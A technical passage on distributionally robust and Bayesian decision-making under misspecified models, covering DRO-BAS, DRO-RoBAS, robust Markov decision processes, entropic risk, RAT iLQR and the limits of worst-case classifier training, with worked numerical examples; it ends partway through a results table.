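The posteriors so far express uncertainty about θ. Another approach expresses uncertainty about P itself and derives the uncertainty about θ from that. The usual prior is a Dirichlet process, which combines a guess P₀ with a strength α, here the number of cases that the guess is worth. After n observations, the mean of the posterior is

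α/(α + n) × P₀ + n/(α + n) × P̂

where P̂ is the empirical distribution. Wang and Wang observe that minimising the expected loss under this mixture is regularised ERM, with the expected loss under P₀ as the penalty and α/n as its weight. If P₀ generates inputs with mean zero and independent coordinates of variance 1, and gives every case the label 0, the penalty for squared error is ‖θ‖². Ridge regression therefore acts as if the learner had also seen α such cases.

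Wang and Wang suggest that almost any penalty fits this pattern, but they construct a distribution that changes with the rule being assessed, and a prior must be the same for every rule. The expected squared error of a linear predictor is always quadratic in θ, so no choice of P₀ can produce the lasso penalty.

Simon Lyddon and colleagues used the same prior in 2018 to build a posterior for the parameters of a possibly wrong model. Charita Dellaporta and colleagues later combined it with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). With α = 0, their procedure works as follows:

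1. Draw random weights for the observed cases from a distribution that treats the cases alike.
2. Find the θ whose distribution P_θ is nearest to the weighted data in MMD.
3. Repeat many times and use the collection of θ values as the posterior.

The spread of this posterior comes from reweighting the data, so it does not depend on the noise the model assumes. If step 2 used squared error in the example with a hundred cases, 20 of them bad, the posterior for the mean would have a standard deviation of 0.32 instead of 0.1. The MMD in step 2 limits the influence of outliers, so the method addresses both contamination and false confidence. But it still chooses from a wrong family, and the nearest member in MMD may be as unsuitable for the decision as the nearest in KL.

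### Averages and worst cases over the posterior

A posterior does not yet give a decision. The standard Bayesian choice minimises the expected loss averaged over the posterior. Write ℓ for the loss of the rule under consideration and P̄ for the posterior predictive distribution. Then

E_posterior[E_{P_θ}[ℓ]] = E_P̄[ℓ]

so the learner acts on the single distribution P̄. Doubt about θ affects the decision only through this average. If the posterior gives equal probability to two models, in which the bad case has probability 0.1 and 0.3, the average for B is 1.6 and the learner chooses B. A learner who is certain that the probability is 0.2 makes the same choice.

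James Watson and Chris Holmes add an adversary in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2014). They take a KL ball around the learner's distribution for the quantities that enter the loss, and track each action's worst expected loss over the ball as the radius grows. They distinguish whether the choice of action is robust from whether the estimate of its expected loss is. If A's loss were 5, B would still be the better choice at a radius of 0.1, even though its worst expected loss would rise from 1.6 to 3.16.

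Watson and Holmes point to Hansen and Sargent's proposal to set the radius by how often a statistical test would confuse the two models given the available data. If the models put the probability of a bad case at 0.2 and 0.3 respectively, the best test errs about 40 per cent of the time with five cases and about 0.5 per cent with five hundred. Like the coverage methods, this approach does not account for a later shift. A reply, *Some comments about James Watson's and Chris Holmes' "Approximate Models and Robust Decisions"* (2016), objects that KL balls are too abstract to calibrate except case by case, and asks whether every distribution in the ball corresponds to some likelihood and prior.

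Other proposals combine the ball with the posterior in different ways. Bayesian DRO, which Alexander Shapiro, Enlu Zhou and Yifan Lin introduced in 2023, finds the worst case around each member of the family and averages the results:

E_posterior[ max { E_Q[ℓ] : KL(Q, P_θ) ≤ r } ]

Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2025), in *Decision Making under Model Misspecification*, object to averaging worst cases, because a risk-averse learner wants the worst case over a single set. Their earlier method, DRO with Bayesian ambiguity sets (DRO-BAS), has two versions. One uses a set of distributions Q in a ball around the posterior predictive P̄, KL(Q, P̄) ≤ r. The other limits Q's average divergence from the members P_θ of the model family, E_posterior[KL(Q, P_θ)] ≤ r.

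The table gives the values for B with the two equally likely models and r = 0.05. Rule A has a value of 2 in every row.

| Criterion | Value for B |
|---|---|
| Posterior average | 1.60 |
| Worse of the two models | 2.40 |
| Bayesian DRO | 2.63 |
| DRO-BAS, average distance | 2.01 |
| DRO-BAS, ball around the predictive | 2.68 |

Part of this order holds in general. If the adversary picks a distribution within r of each member, the posterior average of those picks lies within r of P̄, because KL is convex. Bayesian DRO therefore always falls between the posterior average and the worst case around the predictive. Convexity also implies that every distribution within the average-distance limit lies in the ball around P̄. The average-distance set can be empty. Here no distribution satisfies the limit if r is below 0.034, because the two models are too far apart.

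As the posterior concentrates on one member of the model family, Bayesian DRO and both versions of DRO-BAS become the worst case over a KL ball around that member. If the family is wrong, the ball's radius r then has to cover the whole modelling error.

Ma, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Bayesian distributionally robust variational inequalities*, instead restrict the adversary to distributions in the model family. They model the data as a mixture of fixed components, such as market returns in different economic conditions, and let the adversary choose the mixture weights from a region of high posterior probability. The number of weights does not grow with the sample size, so the computation remains manageable. But the coverage guarantee assumes that the true distribution is such a mixture. If it is not, the region shrinks around the mixture closest to the true distribution in KL divergence, and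 the adversary still cannot choose a distribution outside the family.

### When outliers move the centre

Outliers can pull a KL ball towards the wrong distributions. Dellaporta and colleagues fitted a normal model to data with 20 per cent outliers, then measured the distance from the fitted predictive distribution to the true distribution of the clean data and to a "pathological" distribution with a larger mean.

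| Measure | Pathological distribution | True distribution |
|---|---|---|
| KL from the ordinary posterior predictive | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Average KL over the ordinary posterior | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| MMD from the robust posterior predictive | 0.65 | 0.55 |

A KL ball of radius 0.3 around the ordinary predictive contains the pathological distribution but not the true one. Any radius large enough to include the true distribution also lets the adversary choose the pathological one. An MMD ball of radius 0.6 around a different centre contains the true distribution but not the pathological one. Because both the centre and the distance measure change, the comparison does not show how much each contributes. The MMD values for the two distributions are also not far apart.

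The last row describes their new method, DRO with robust Bayesian ambiguity sets (DRO-RoBAS). It takes the worst case over an MMD ball centred on the predictive distribution from the MMD-based posterior. With high probability, the distance from this centre to the data-generating distribution is at most that of the nearest member of the model family, plus a term of order 1/√n. Under Huber's contamination model, with a share ε of contamination and an otherwise correct family, the distance from the centre to the clean distribution is at most 4ε plus a similar term. At ε = 0.2, the 4ε term is 0.8, which is a weak guarantee because MMD with a Gaussian kernel cannot exceed 1.41.

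One test of the method used the newsvendor problem, the stock-ordering problem that Scarf studied. Each unsold unit costs 3 and each unit of unmet demand costs 8. The learner had 20 observations and assumed a normal distribution, but demand came from two separate groups. The ordinary posterior was centred between the groups, where demand rarely lies. If demand were 10 or 30 with equal probability, ordering 20 units would cost 55 on average, while ordering 30 units would cost only 30.

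DRO-BAS and Bayesian DRO needed very large radii to compensate and had high costs. The robust posterior had two peaks, so its predictive distribution could represent both groups, although no single member of the family can. Mixing over members helped here, but it caused the failure in the regression experiment. An MMD ball around the raw data, which uses no model, generally had a lower average cost than the robust posterior with one product, and a lower mean and variance of cost with five.

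The case for DRO-RoBAS is stronger when the training data contain outliers. With 10 or 20 per cent contamination, it had a better combination of mean cost and variance than the other methods, although at 10 per cent the MMD ball around the raw data matched it once the ball's radius reached 0.2. With no contamination, both versions of DRO-BAS beat both MMD methods. In a portfolio problem with 100 observations of five assets, three of them contaminated, DRO-RoBAS maintained its performance while the other methods did worse.

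The test data were clean, so the experiments with outliers measure how well the methods recover from contaminated training data, not how well they protect against a later shift. DRO-RoBAS also takes more computation than the alternatives.

### Penalties for posterior and likelihood sensitivity

The variance penalty for small φ-divergence balls has a Bayesian counterpart. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*, let the adversary change the posterior within a radius ε and every member P_θ within a radius δ. For small radii and a smooth φ with φ″(1) = 1, the worst expected loss is approximately

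E_P̄[ℓ] + √(2δ) × E_posterior[SD_{P_θ}(ℓ)] + √(2ε) × SD_posterior(E_{P_θ}[ℓ])

where SD is the standard deviation. The derivation applies the earlier expansion twice, to the losses under each member and then to the members' expected losses. The δ term measures likelihood sensitivity, which is how much the loss varies when θ is known. The ε term measures posterior sensitivity, which is how much the expected loss depends on θ.

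For B with the two equally likely models, the approximation is 1.6 + 3.03√(2δ) + 0.8√(2ε). With δ = 0.05 and ε = 0 it gives 2.56, close to the exact Bayesian DRO value of 2.63. If further data showed that the probability was 0.2, the coefficient 0.8 would fall to zero and 3.03 would become 3.2. Learning removes the sensitivity to the posterior, but the sensitivity to the likelihood remains unless the loss is constant under each member of the model family. Both penalties are zero for A.

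Gotoh and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a seller who chooses a price p. Demand is normal with standard deviation 3 and mean a + bp, and the posterior means of a and b are 5 and −0.5. Expected revenue peaks at 12.5 when the price is 5. Lowering the price to 4 reduces expected revenue by 4 per cent, likelihood sensitivity by 20 per cent and posterior sensitivity by 36 per cent. The last figure depends on an odd posterior, which gives a 42 per cent chance that demand rises with price.

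If the adversary pays for KL divergence instead of having a budget, the connection to the posterior average becomes exact. Let ent_θ be the entropic risk of a rule under P_θ at a given η, and let 1/κ be the price of changing the posterior. The worst case, net of both prices, is

(1/κ) log E_posterior[exp(κ × ent_θ)]

As κ falls to zero, this becomes the posterior average of the entropic risks. At κ = η, the two exponentials combine, leaving the entropic risk of the posterior predictive. As κ grows to infinity, it becomes the highest entropic risk under any member, which is the criterion of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues. For B at η = 0.05, the values in these three cases are 1.86, 1.88 and 2.75. The learner can therefore set distrust of the posterior (κ) separately from distrust of the likelihood (η), or treat them alike by setting κ = η.

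Likelihood sensitivity is still computed from the assumed likelihood, so the adjustment is smallest where the model most understates the risk. For example, if the model gives B's losses a standard deviation of 1 instead of 3.2, the penalty is less than a third of what it should be.

### Choices that the data do not settle

The protection that MMD offers depends on the kernel. Suppose 80 per cent of the data are at 0 and 20 per cent are outliers at 10, and we choose the single point nearest to the data in MMD. With the kernel exp(−(x − y)²/(2h²)), that point is 0 for h = 1, 0.38 for h = 5 and almost exactly the mean, 2, for h = 100. A wide kernel therefore makes MMD sensitive to outliers. A very narrow kernel treats almost any two distinct values as equally far apart, so a prediction close to the data scores about the same as one far away.

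A lower learning rate w makes the learner rely more on the prior, which is not always cautious. Suppose the prior for the bad case's probability is worth ten cases, one of them bad, and 30 of the 100 cases in the data are bad. Ordinary Bayes estimates the probability at 31/110 ≈ 0.28, so the learner chooses A. With w = 0.1, the data count as ten cases, three of them bad, and the estimate falls to 4/20 = 0.20, so the learner chooses B. If the true probability is 0.3, the tempered posterior leads to the worse decision for every w below 0.3.

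None of these posteriors can correct a systematic error that leaves no trace in the data. Suppose the true probability of the bad case is 0.3, but enough bad cases go unrecorded that the observed share is 0.2. With plenty of data and a sound model of the records, every posterior above is centred near 0.2. A coarsened posterior with α = 1,250 has a standard deviation of 0.011, so it gives almost no probability to values near 0.3. A smaller α would widen it, but B's expected loss is proportional to the probability of the bad case, so a wider posterior with the same mean leaves B's average loss at 1.6 and the learner still chooses B.

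With a KL ball around the predictive distribution, the learner would choose A at any radius above 0.0074. The ball would include the true distribution only if its radius were at least 0.028. The learner has no basis in the records for choosing either value.

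## Decisions taken over many steps

So far the learner has made one decision and incurred one loss. A robot or a stock manager makes a sequence of decisions, each affecting the situation in which the next is made, so an error in the model can do harm at every step.

The standard model for such problems is a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the learner observes a state s and chooses an action a. The next state s′ follows a distribution P(s, a) that depends only on the current state and action, and the learner incurs a loss c(s, a, s′). A policy assigns each state an action or a probability distribution over actions. The goal is a policy that minimises the expected sum of losses, where a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies a loss t steps ahead by γ^t.

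Let v(s) be the lowest expected sum from state s. It satisfies the Bellman equation

v(s) = min_a E_{s′ ~ P(s, a)}[c(s, a, s′) + γv(s′)]

To solve it, the learner starts from any guess for v and repeatedly replaces it with the right side. If two guesses differ by at most Δ in every state, the results differ by at most γΔ. With γ = 0.9, the error falls by a factor of 100 in 44 rounds.

### The robust Bellman equation

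In a robust MDP, the adversary picks the transition probabilities from a set. Suppose the adversary may choose separately for each state and action, from a set U(s, a). Then

v(s) = min_a max_{p ∈ U(s, a)} E_{s′ ~ p}[c(s, a, s′) + γv(s′)]

The inner maximum is the one-step problem of the earlier sections, with c + γv(s′) as the loss, so U(s, a) can be a KL or Wasserstein ball around the estimated probabilities. Taking the maximum does not enlarge the difference between two guesses at v, so the repeated calculation converges as fast as before.

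The equation works because of this independence. A set is sa-rectangular if the adversary can choose independently for every state and action. In an s-rectangular set, the adversary chooses independently for each state, but the choices for different actions within a state may be linked. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, explains why independence helps by fixing the learner's policy. An adversary who can choose independently in each state then faces an ordinary MDP, in which an "action" is a choice of transition probabilities.

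If the set links the states, even finding the worst case for a fixed policy can be NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large instance in reasonable time. In the proof, the adversary tries to keep the process away from one state for as long as possible, and doing this perfectly amounts to finding a route through a network that visits every point exactly once. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) adds that without rectangularity, no robust update shrinks its error at each round.

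One of Grand-Clément's examples, restated here with losses, shows how much the details of the set matter. A process moves from a start state to a good or a bad state and then returns to the start. Action 1 leads to the good state with probability p, and action 2 does so with probability 1 − p. The loss is 1 in the bad state and 0 in the good state, and γ is 0.9.

| What the adversary may choose | Best policy | Worst expected sum of losses |
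|---|---|---|
| p = 0 or p = 1, fixed throughout | Pick at random once, then use the action that works | 0.45 |
| Any p from 0 to 1, fixed throughout | Pick at random every time | 2.37 |
| A separate p for each action | Any | 4.74 |

In the first row, one move reveals p, and the learner makes no further mistakes. In the second, the adversary can set p to 1/2, which leaves nothing to learn. In the third, the adversary sends both actions to the bad state. For s-rectangular sets, the theory under which the learner can ignore the past requires the set to be convex, and the set in the first row is not. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that the best policy may have to randomise even when the set is convex, as the second row illustrates.

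### Why independent choices can be too cautious

Suppose a courier flies out and back and uses either rule A or rule B on each leg. Rule A has a loss of 2 per leg. Rule B has a loss of 8 with probability 0.3 in a headwind and 0.1 in a tailwind, and no loss otherwise. If the wind stays the same all day, one leg has a headwind and the other a tailwind, so the expected loss for the round trip is 3.2 under B and 4 under A. A rectangular set lets the adversary choose a headwind on both legs. This raises B's worst expected loss to 4.8, so the learner picks A.

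Estimation errors cause the same problem. Suppose a task passes once through each of 100 states, and the learner has estimated a separate probability for B's bad case in each, with independent errors of equal size. The errors partly cancel, so the 95 per cent interval for the total expected loss is only 10 times as wide as the interval for one state. A rectangular set built from the separate intervals allows a range for the total that is 100 times as wide. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) points out that the sets that use limited data best are often ellipsoids, which are not rectangular, and proposes an algorithm for them with a guarantee of global optimality.

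Other proposals relax independence only partly. In r-rectangular sets, a few shared factors determine all the transition probabilities, and the adversary can change only the factors. In a numerical example, *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) finds that such a set gives a less pessimistic worst case than an s-rectangular set with the same budget. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes a mixed model that uses shared factors for some states and independent choices for the rest.

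Another model, known as "lightning does not strike twice", limits how often the adversary may depart from the nominal probabilities. Suppose the courier flies ten legs, the nominal probability of the bad case is 0.2, and the adversary may raise it to 0.3 on at most three of them. Using B throughout then costs at most 18.4 on average, compared with 20 for A. If the adversary could raise the probability on every leg, B's worst-case average would be 24. The learner can still solve the problem step by step if the state includes the number of departures so far.

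Grand-Clément also describes a generalisation, k-rectangularity, in which the adversary's past choices can leave at most k different sets of future options. This generalisation assumes that the learner sees the probabilities the adversary chose, but real data usually show only the resulting state. The number k can also be very large.

### One KL budget for the whole sequence

Control engineers often model a system by its equations of motion plus random noise. Ian Petersen, Matthew James and Paul Dupuis studied an adversary who may change the distribution of the entire noise sequence, within a KL divergence δ of the nominal one. The adversary can spend the budget on a few steps or spread it out, and can make the noise at one step depend on earlier noise. If J is the total loss over a fixed number of steps, they proved that

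min_policy max_{KL(Q, P̂) ≤ δ} E_Q[J] = min_{η > 0} { min_policy ent(η) + δ/η }

where ent(η) is the entropic risk of J under the nominal noise. This is the earlier formula for a KL ball, with the whole noise sequence as a single case. The theorem assumes that losses are never negative, that some policy has a finite entropic risk for some η, and that without the KL limit the adversary could make the expected loss of any policy as large as it liked.

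The budget links all the steps, so the set is not rectangular. The problem is still manageable because, for a fixed η, the adversary pays for KL divergence instead of having a budget. The divergence between two sequences is the sum of the expected divergences at each step, so the adversary can pay as it goes. The exponential of a sum is also a product, which gives a Bellman equation for entropic risk:

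v(s) = min_a (1/η) log E_{s′ ~ P(s, a)}[exp(η × (c(s, a, s′) + v(s′)))]

With discounting, the learner must use ηγ at the second step, ηγ² at the third, and so on. The best action in a given state can then change over time.

*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria* (Noorani, Mavridis and Baras, 2022) uses the duality to bound the probability of a large total loss. For non-negative losses, Markov's inequality implies that the probability of a total loss of x or more is at most (ent(η) + δ/η)/x for every distribution in the ball. If the entropic risk is 5 at η = 0.5 and δ is 0.5, the probability of a total loss of 20 or more is at most 0.3.

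### Plans that change when the learner reconsiders

A criterion is time-consistent if a plan that is best at the start is still best when the learner reassesses it later. Undiscounted entropic risk is time-consistent because past losses only add a constant to it, but CVaR of the total loss is not.

Suppose a fair coin gives a loss of 10 or 0, and the learner then chooses between A, with a loss of 2, and B, with a loss of 8 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise. The learner wants to minimise CVaR at α = 0.5, which is the average total loss in the worst half of cases. These are the cases in which the coin gives a loss of 10. The average in these cases is 11.6 with B and 12 with A, so the best plan is to choose B after losing 10. But once the learner has lost 10, the CVaR of the remaining loss is 3.2 for B and 2 for A, so the learner abandons the plan and chooses A.

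Including the accumulated loss in the state solves the problem. CVaR is the minimum over a threshold z of z + E[(J − z)₊]/α. For a fixed z, minimising the expected excess over z is an ordinary MDP once the state includes the accumulated loss. Here z = 10 is an optimal threshold. After a loss of 10, every further unit counts in full, so the learner minimises the average further loss and keeps to B. The drawbacks are a larger state space and a search over z.

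Alternatively, the learner can apply CVaR at every step, which gives the robust Bellman equation with an adversary that can multiply each transition's probability by at most 1/α. This is time-consistent, but these factors compound over the steps. With α = 0.5, the adversary can make a ten-step sequence 1,024 times as probable as under the model, whereas CVaR of the total at the same α lets it only double the probability.

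### RAT iLQR: tuning the risk parameter during control

Nishimura, Mehr and colleagues (2020), in *RAT iLQR*, turn the theorem of Petersen, James and Dupuis into a robot controller. The user supplies δ, and the controller searches for η each time it plans:

1. Draw ten candidate values of η.
2. For each, improve a plan for the next two seconds by repeatedly approximating the robot's motion as linear and the loss as quadratic. Under these approximations the entropic Bellman equation has an exact solution.
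3. Keep the three candidates with the lowest ent(η) + δ/η, draw new ones near them, and repeat.
4. Carry out the first action of the resulting plan, then plan again from the new state.

If η is too large, the entropic risk is infinite, which control engineers call "neurotic breakdown". The probability of a Gaussian disturbance w with standard deviation σ falls like exp(−w²/(2σ²)), while the exponential of a quadratic loss grows like exp(ηkw²) for some constant k. The average of the exponential loss is therefore infinite once ηk reaches 1/(2σ²). The largest usable η depends on the robot's current state, so a value that works in one state may fail in another.

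In the simulated test, a robot had to avoid a pedestrian crossing its path. The controller assumed Gaussian noise in the pedestrian's motion, but the true noise was a mixture of several Gaussians. Nishimura and colleagues compared RAT iLQR with the same controller at δ = 0 (iLQG) and with PETS, a planner that samples from the true distribution. They ran each controller 30 times.

| Controller | Smallest distance to pedestrian, mean ± standard deviation | Collisions |
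|---|---|---|
| RAT iLQR | 1.26 ± 0.51 m | 0 |
| iLQG | 0.94 ± 0.62 m | 1 |
| PETS | 0.87 ± 0.69 m | 4 |

The difference between zero collisions and one could easily be chance. The gap in mean distance between RAT iLQR and iLQG is about twice its standard error, which is better evidence. PETS did worst even though it knew the true distribution. But it also searches for plans less efficiently and does not allow for later corrections, so the comparison does not isolate the value of robustness.

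Tuning η had a clearer benefit. RAT iLQR reduced the average deviation from the intended path by 39, 34 and 16 per cent at KL divergences of 1.34, 7.78 and 32.02, compared with a controller that always used the largest feasible η. Neither controller had a collision. The reduction was smaller at larger divergences because a larger δ moves the chosen η closer to the maximum.

Nishimura and colleagues calculated δ in advance from the true distribution, which a real robot would not know. They leave estimating δ during operation to future work. The largest δ, 32.02, is also extreme, because a KL divergence within that bound allows the adversary to make an event certain when the model gives it a probability of one in 80 trillion. Planning took 0.27 seconds for each 0.1-second step, which is too slow for real use without further work.

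### What an entropy bonus protects against

Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial and error, usually using rewards r, the negatives of losses. Many algorithms add a bonus for the policy's entropy, H(π), which is high when the policy spreads its choices over many actions. Practitioners had noticed that policies trained this way perform well under disturbances. Eysenbach and Levine (2021) prove in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* that the bonus corresponds to an adversary who changes the rewards.

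For one decision among K actions and a bonus of weight λ, the result takes a simple form. The adversary may replace r with any r̃ for which the average of exp((r(a) − r̃(a))/λ) over the actions is at most 1. By Jensen's inequality, the lowest expected reward the adversary can impose on a policy π is

E_π[r] + λH(π) − λ log K

The last term is the same for every policy, so maximising reward plus entropy also maximises the worst-case reward.

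Suppose two actions have rewards of 2 and 1, and λ = 1. The best policy picks the first action 73 per cent of the time. Its expected reward is 1.73 if the assumed rewards are right and 1.62 in the worst case. Always picking the first action gives 2 if the rewards are right but 1.31 in the worst case. The adversary cannot cut a reward by more than λ log K, which is 0.69 here and 0.07 if λ is 0.1. Protection therefore requires a large bonus, and even a large bonus does not protect against an action whose true reward is far below the assumed one.

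Noorani and colleagues connect the same bonus with optimism. An entropic calculation also gives 1.62 for a random choice between the two actions that a helper tilts towards high rewards. The optimistic and adversarial readings are compatible because the learner acts as the helper when choosing actions, while the adversary controls the rewards.

In sequential decisions, the adversary's limit applies to the expected total over the states the policy visits. The set of choices open to the adversary therefore depends on the policy, unlike an ordinary ambiguity set.

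Protection against changed transitions is weaker and requires a different reward. If rewards are positive and an episode lasts T steps, the learner should train on

(1/T) × log r + entropy of the next state

With an entropy bonus of weight 1, the resulting objective is a lower bound on the worst-case reward plus entropy, for the original r. Eysenbach and Levine prove a similar bound without the entropy term when the adversary can change both rewards and transitions. The allowed changes keep the expected sum, over visited states, of log Σ p/p̃ at or below a limit ε. Here p is the training transition probability, p̃ is the adversary's, and the inner sum runs over actions and next states. Making a common transition very rare uses up much of the limit. For discrete actions, ε is at least T times the policy's average entropy, so more random policies have larger sets of allowed changes.

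Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that these sets differ from the usual KL sets and that the policies may not be robust over KL sets. The next state's entropy is also hard to estimate, though the learner can ignore it if it is the same everywhere.

Their experiments broadly fit the theory. In a simulated task of inserting a peg into a hole, they searched for the most harmful shift of the hole. When the shift was small, policies trained with and without the bonus almost always succeeded. At 1.5 and 2 centimetres, only the policy trained with the bonus did, and neither could handle larger shifts. When they displaced an object midway through a pushing task, only the policy trained with the largest bonus withstood the larger displacements.

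### A risk-sensitive learner under distribution shift

Enders, Harrison and Schiffer (2024) directly compared an entropic objective with an entropy bonus in *Risk-Sensitive Soft Actor-Critic for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning under Distribution Shifts*. An agent on a grid of 25 cells collects items and delivers them to a fixed cell. It receives a reward of 15 for each delivery and −1 for each move, and items vanish after ten steps. They trained the agent on one spatial distribution of items and tested it on eleven others. Each score below is the agent's improvement over a simple greedy rule, as a percentage of the improvement achieved by an agent trained on the new distribution.

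| Training method | Score on new distributions | Effect on the original distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Standard soft actor-critic | 20 | (baseline) |
| Entropic objective | up to 53 | better, unless risk aversion is extreme |
| Permanent entropy bonus | up to 60 | worse |
| At least 40% of items placed at random in training | about 60–80 | better with a little randomness, worse with a lot |

The entropic objective beat the entropy bonus overall if performance on the original distribution had a weight of at least 37 per cent. Randomising the training data improved robustness the most, but it requires control over the training environment and some idea of which changes to expect. The highest scores come from the best settings in each range, and a learner without data from the new distributions would have to guess these settings. When risk aversion became too strong, training grew unstable and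 performance collapsed.

The algorithm differs from the theory in two ways. Its Bellman equation keeps the risk parameter constant, which is accurate only for γ close to 1. More seriously, each update uses only one sampled next state. The entropic risk of a single draw is the loss of that draw, so averaging over many updates gives the ordinary mean. For rule B at η = 0.1 this would produce 1.6 instead of 2.19. The exponential weighting therefore acts only on the policy's random choice of action, and it disappears if the policy is deterministic. Enders and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is biased and report that it works well in practice. An earlier version with an unbiased target was numerically unstable. The algorithm does improve results in their tests, but the KL duality may not explain the improvement.

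### Wrong sets, long horizons and unvisited states

The coverage guarantee from the section on the radius also holds for robust MDPs, provided the set contains the true transition probabilities. A wrong set can be too pessimistic or give too little protection. For example, a set that allows small errors in every state is too pessimistic for the courier with a steady wind, but does not protect against one large error in a single state.

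The choice of set matters more in long tasks. If the adversary may add a one per cent chance of irreversible failure at each step, the worst case over 100 steps includes a 63 per cent chance of failure. A radius that seems modest for one decision can therefore lead the learner to refuse the task or stop moving. Nishimura and colleagues report the latter for a robot in a crowd.

There may also be little data on the states that matter. Suppose a learner tries an action 20 times in some state without a failure. A KL ball around the observed frequencies excludes failure at any radius. Yet the 95 per cent upper confidence limit for the probability of failure is 14 per cent, and if the set includes this value at every step, failure within 100 steps is almost certain in the worst case. Grand-Clément suggests adjusting the radius to the number of observations, which widens the set where data are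 scarce but does not show which of these two extremes is closer to the truth.

If an action never appears in the data, the widest possible uncertainty set allows any outcome for it. The learner therefore evaluates the action by its worst case and avoids it whenever a known alternative is better. This works while the policy stays in familiar states. If a disturbance takes it to a state with no data at all, every action has the same worst case, and the robust Bellman equation assigns them all the same value.

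## Why worst-case training can leave classifiers unchanged

Missing data limit worst-case training, but even when data are plentiful, worst-case training over a φ-divergence ball can select the same classifier as ordinary training.

People usually judge a classifier by its error rate, which is its average 0–1 loss (1 for each wrong prediction and 0 for each correct one). Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved that, of two classifiers, the one with the lower error rate also has the lower worst-case error rate, until the worst case reaches 100 per cent. This holds regardless of which examples each classifier gets wrong.

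### The worst case depends only on the error rate

Let p be the error rate of a classifier on the nominal distribution. The adversary loses nothing by giving all wrong cases one common weight and all correct cases another. Replacing the weights within each set by their average leaves the expected loss unchanged, and because φ is convex, it cannot increase the divergence. The adversary therefore only has to choose the reweighted error rate q, as large as possible, subject to

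p × φ(q/p) + (1 − p) × φ((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ δ

The classifier enters this problem only through p, so two classifiers with the same error rate have the same worst case.

It remains to show that the worst-case error rate rises with p. Suppose the adversary can raise the error rate from p to at most q, with q below 1, and a second classifier has a higher error rate p′. If p′ is at least q, the second classifier is already as bad as the first one's worst case, and the adversary can make it worse. If p′ lies between p and q, moving from p′ to q takes less divergence than from p to q, so the adversary reaches q with some budget left and can raise the error rate further.

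The same classifiers minimise the worst-case and ordinary error rates as long as the lowest achievable worst-case error rate is below 1. Once it reaches 1, the worst-case distribution puts all its weight on misclassified examples, and every classifier with a higher ordinary error rate also has a worst-case error rate of 1.

With φ(t) = (t − 1)²/2, a classifier with error rate p has a worst-case error rate of p + √(2δp(1 − p)), capped at 1. Suppose classifier D gets every case wrong in a group that makes up 5 per cent of the population, and no others, while classifier E is wrong on 6 per cent of every group. At δ = 0.1, the worst-case error rate is 14.7 per cent for D and 16.6 per cent for E. DRO therefore picks D, even though all its errors fall on one group, because the adversary can give extra weight to scattered errors as easily as to concentrated ones.

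The result also affects model selection. Choosing the penalty strength by the worst-case error rate on validation data gives the same value as choosing it by the ordinary error rate.

*Boosted CVaR Classification* (2021) gives the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of a deterministic classifier with error rate p as the smaller of 1 and p/α. A randomised classifier can do better. Suppose two classifiers each get a different tenth of the cases wrong, and α = 0.1. Each has a CVaR of 1. Picking one of them at random for each prediction gives an expected loss of 0.5 on a fifth of the cases, so the CVaR falls to 0.5 while the error rate stays at 10 per cent.

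### What carries over to the losses used in training

The error rate changes in jumps and is hard to minimise directly, so learners minimise a smooth surrogate instead, such as the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−m)). The margin m is positive when the prediction is correct and grows with the classifier's confidence in the correct label. The argument above doesn't apply to surrogates, because they give some misclassified examples larger losses than others. However, Hu and colleagues prove two related results.

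One result concerns a learner who knows the nominal distribution and can choose any function of the inputs. It assumes that φ is differentiable, that the surrogate loss treats the classes alike, and that the loss's non-robust minimiser has the lowest possible error rate. Under these assumptions, the DRO solution predicts the most probable label under the nominal distribution at almost every input to which the worst-case distribution gives weight.

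Suppose the solution predicts label a at an input where label b is more common. The solution minimises the loss under the worst distribution, so a must be more common than b under that distribution. The adversary must therefore have increased a's weight relative to b's. But a is the predicted label, so it has the smaller loss. Moving a little weight from a to b would therefore raise the expected loss without using more of the budget, so the distribution could not have been the worst one.

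The other result covers models of limited flexibility with a single numerical output. Wherever the gradient of the DRO objective is zero, so is the gradient of ERM with a steeper loss, whose slope equals the original slope times a factor that grows with the loss. Entropic risk gives an exact example. At η = 1, the entropic risk of the logistic loss is

log E[exp(log(1 + exp(−m)))] = log(1 + E[exp(−m)])

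With the logistic loss and a KL penalty of weight 1, minimising the penalised worst-case risk is equivalent to empirical risk minimisation with the exponential loss exp(−m), where m is the margin. This is the loss behind AdaBoost. Minimising either loss is meant to give a low error rate on the training distribution, but the exponential loss penalises confident mistakes much more heavily. At m = −5, the slope has magnitude about 1 for the logistic loss and 148 for the exponential loss, so one mislabelled case can have a large effect on a classifier trained with the exponential loss.

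A steeper loss can still change the classifier that a limited model learns. The gains of Duchi and Namkoong's linear classifier on typed digits are therefore compatible with these theorems, but the theorems give no reason to expect them. In regression, the training loss is usually also the loss that matters in use, so a steeper loss can provide protection if the data contain no outliers.

### Letting only the group shares change

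The proofs need an adversary who can weight each case separately. Hu and colleagues therefore ask the user to divide the data into groups, for example by class or by the time and place of collection. The adversary may change each group's share of the population but not the distribution within a group. For φ(t) = (t − 1)²/2 and a small radius, the worst-case error rate is

p + √(2δ) × standard deviation of the group error rates

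If the cases that D gets wrong form one of the groups, D's worst case is still 14.7 per cent. E has the same error rate in every group, so its worst case is 6 per cent and the learner picks E.

Hu and colleagues compared the methods on linear classifiers, using a KL radius of 0.5. The table gives test error rates (%) for the original group shares and the worst shares within that radius.

| Data and groups | ERM, original | DRO, original | Group shares only, original | ERM, worst | DRO, worst | Group shares only, worst |
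|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
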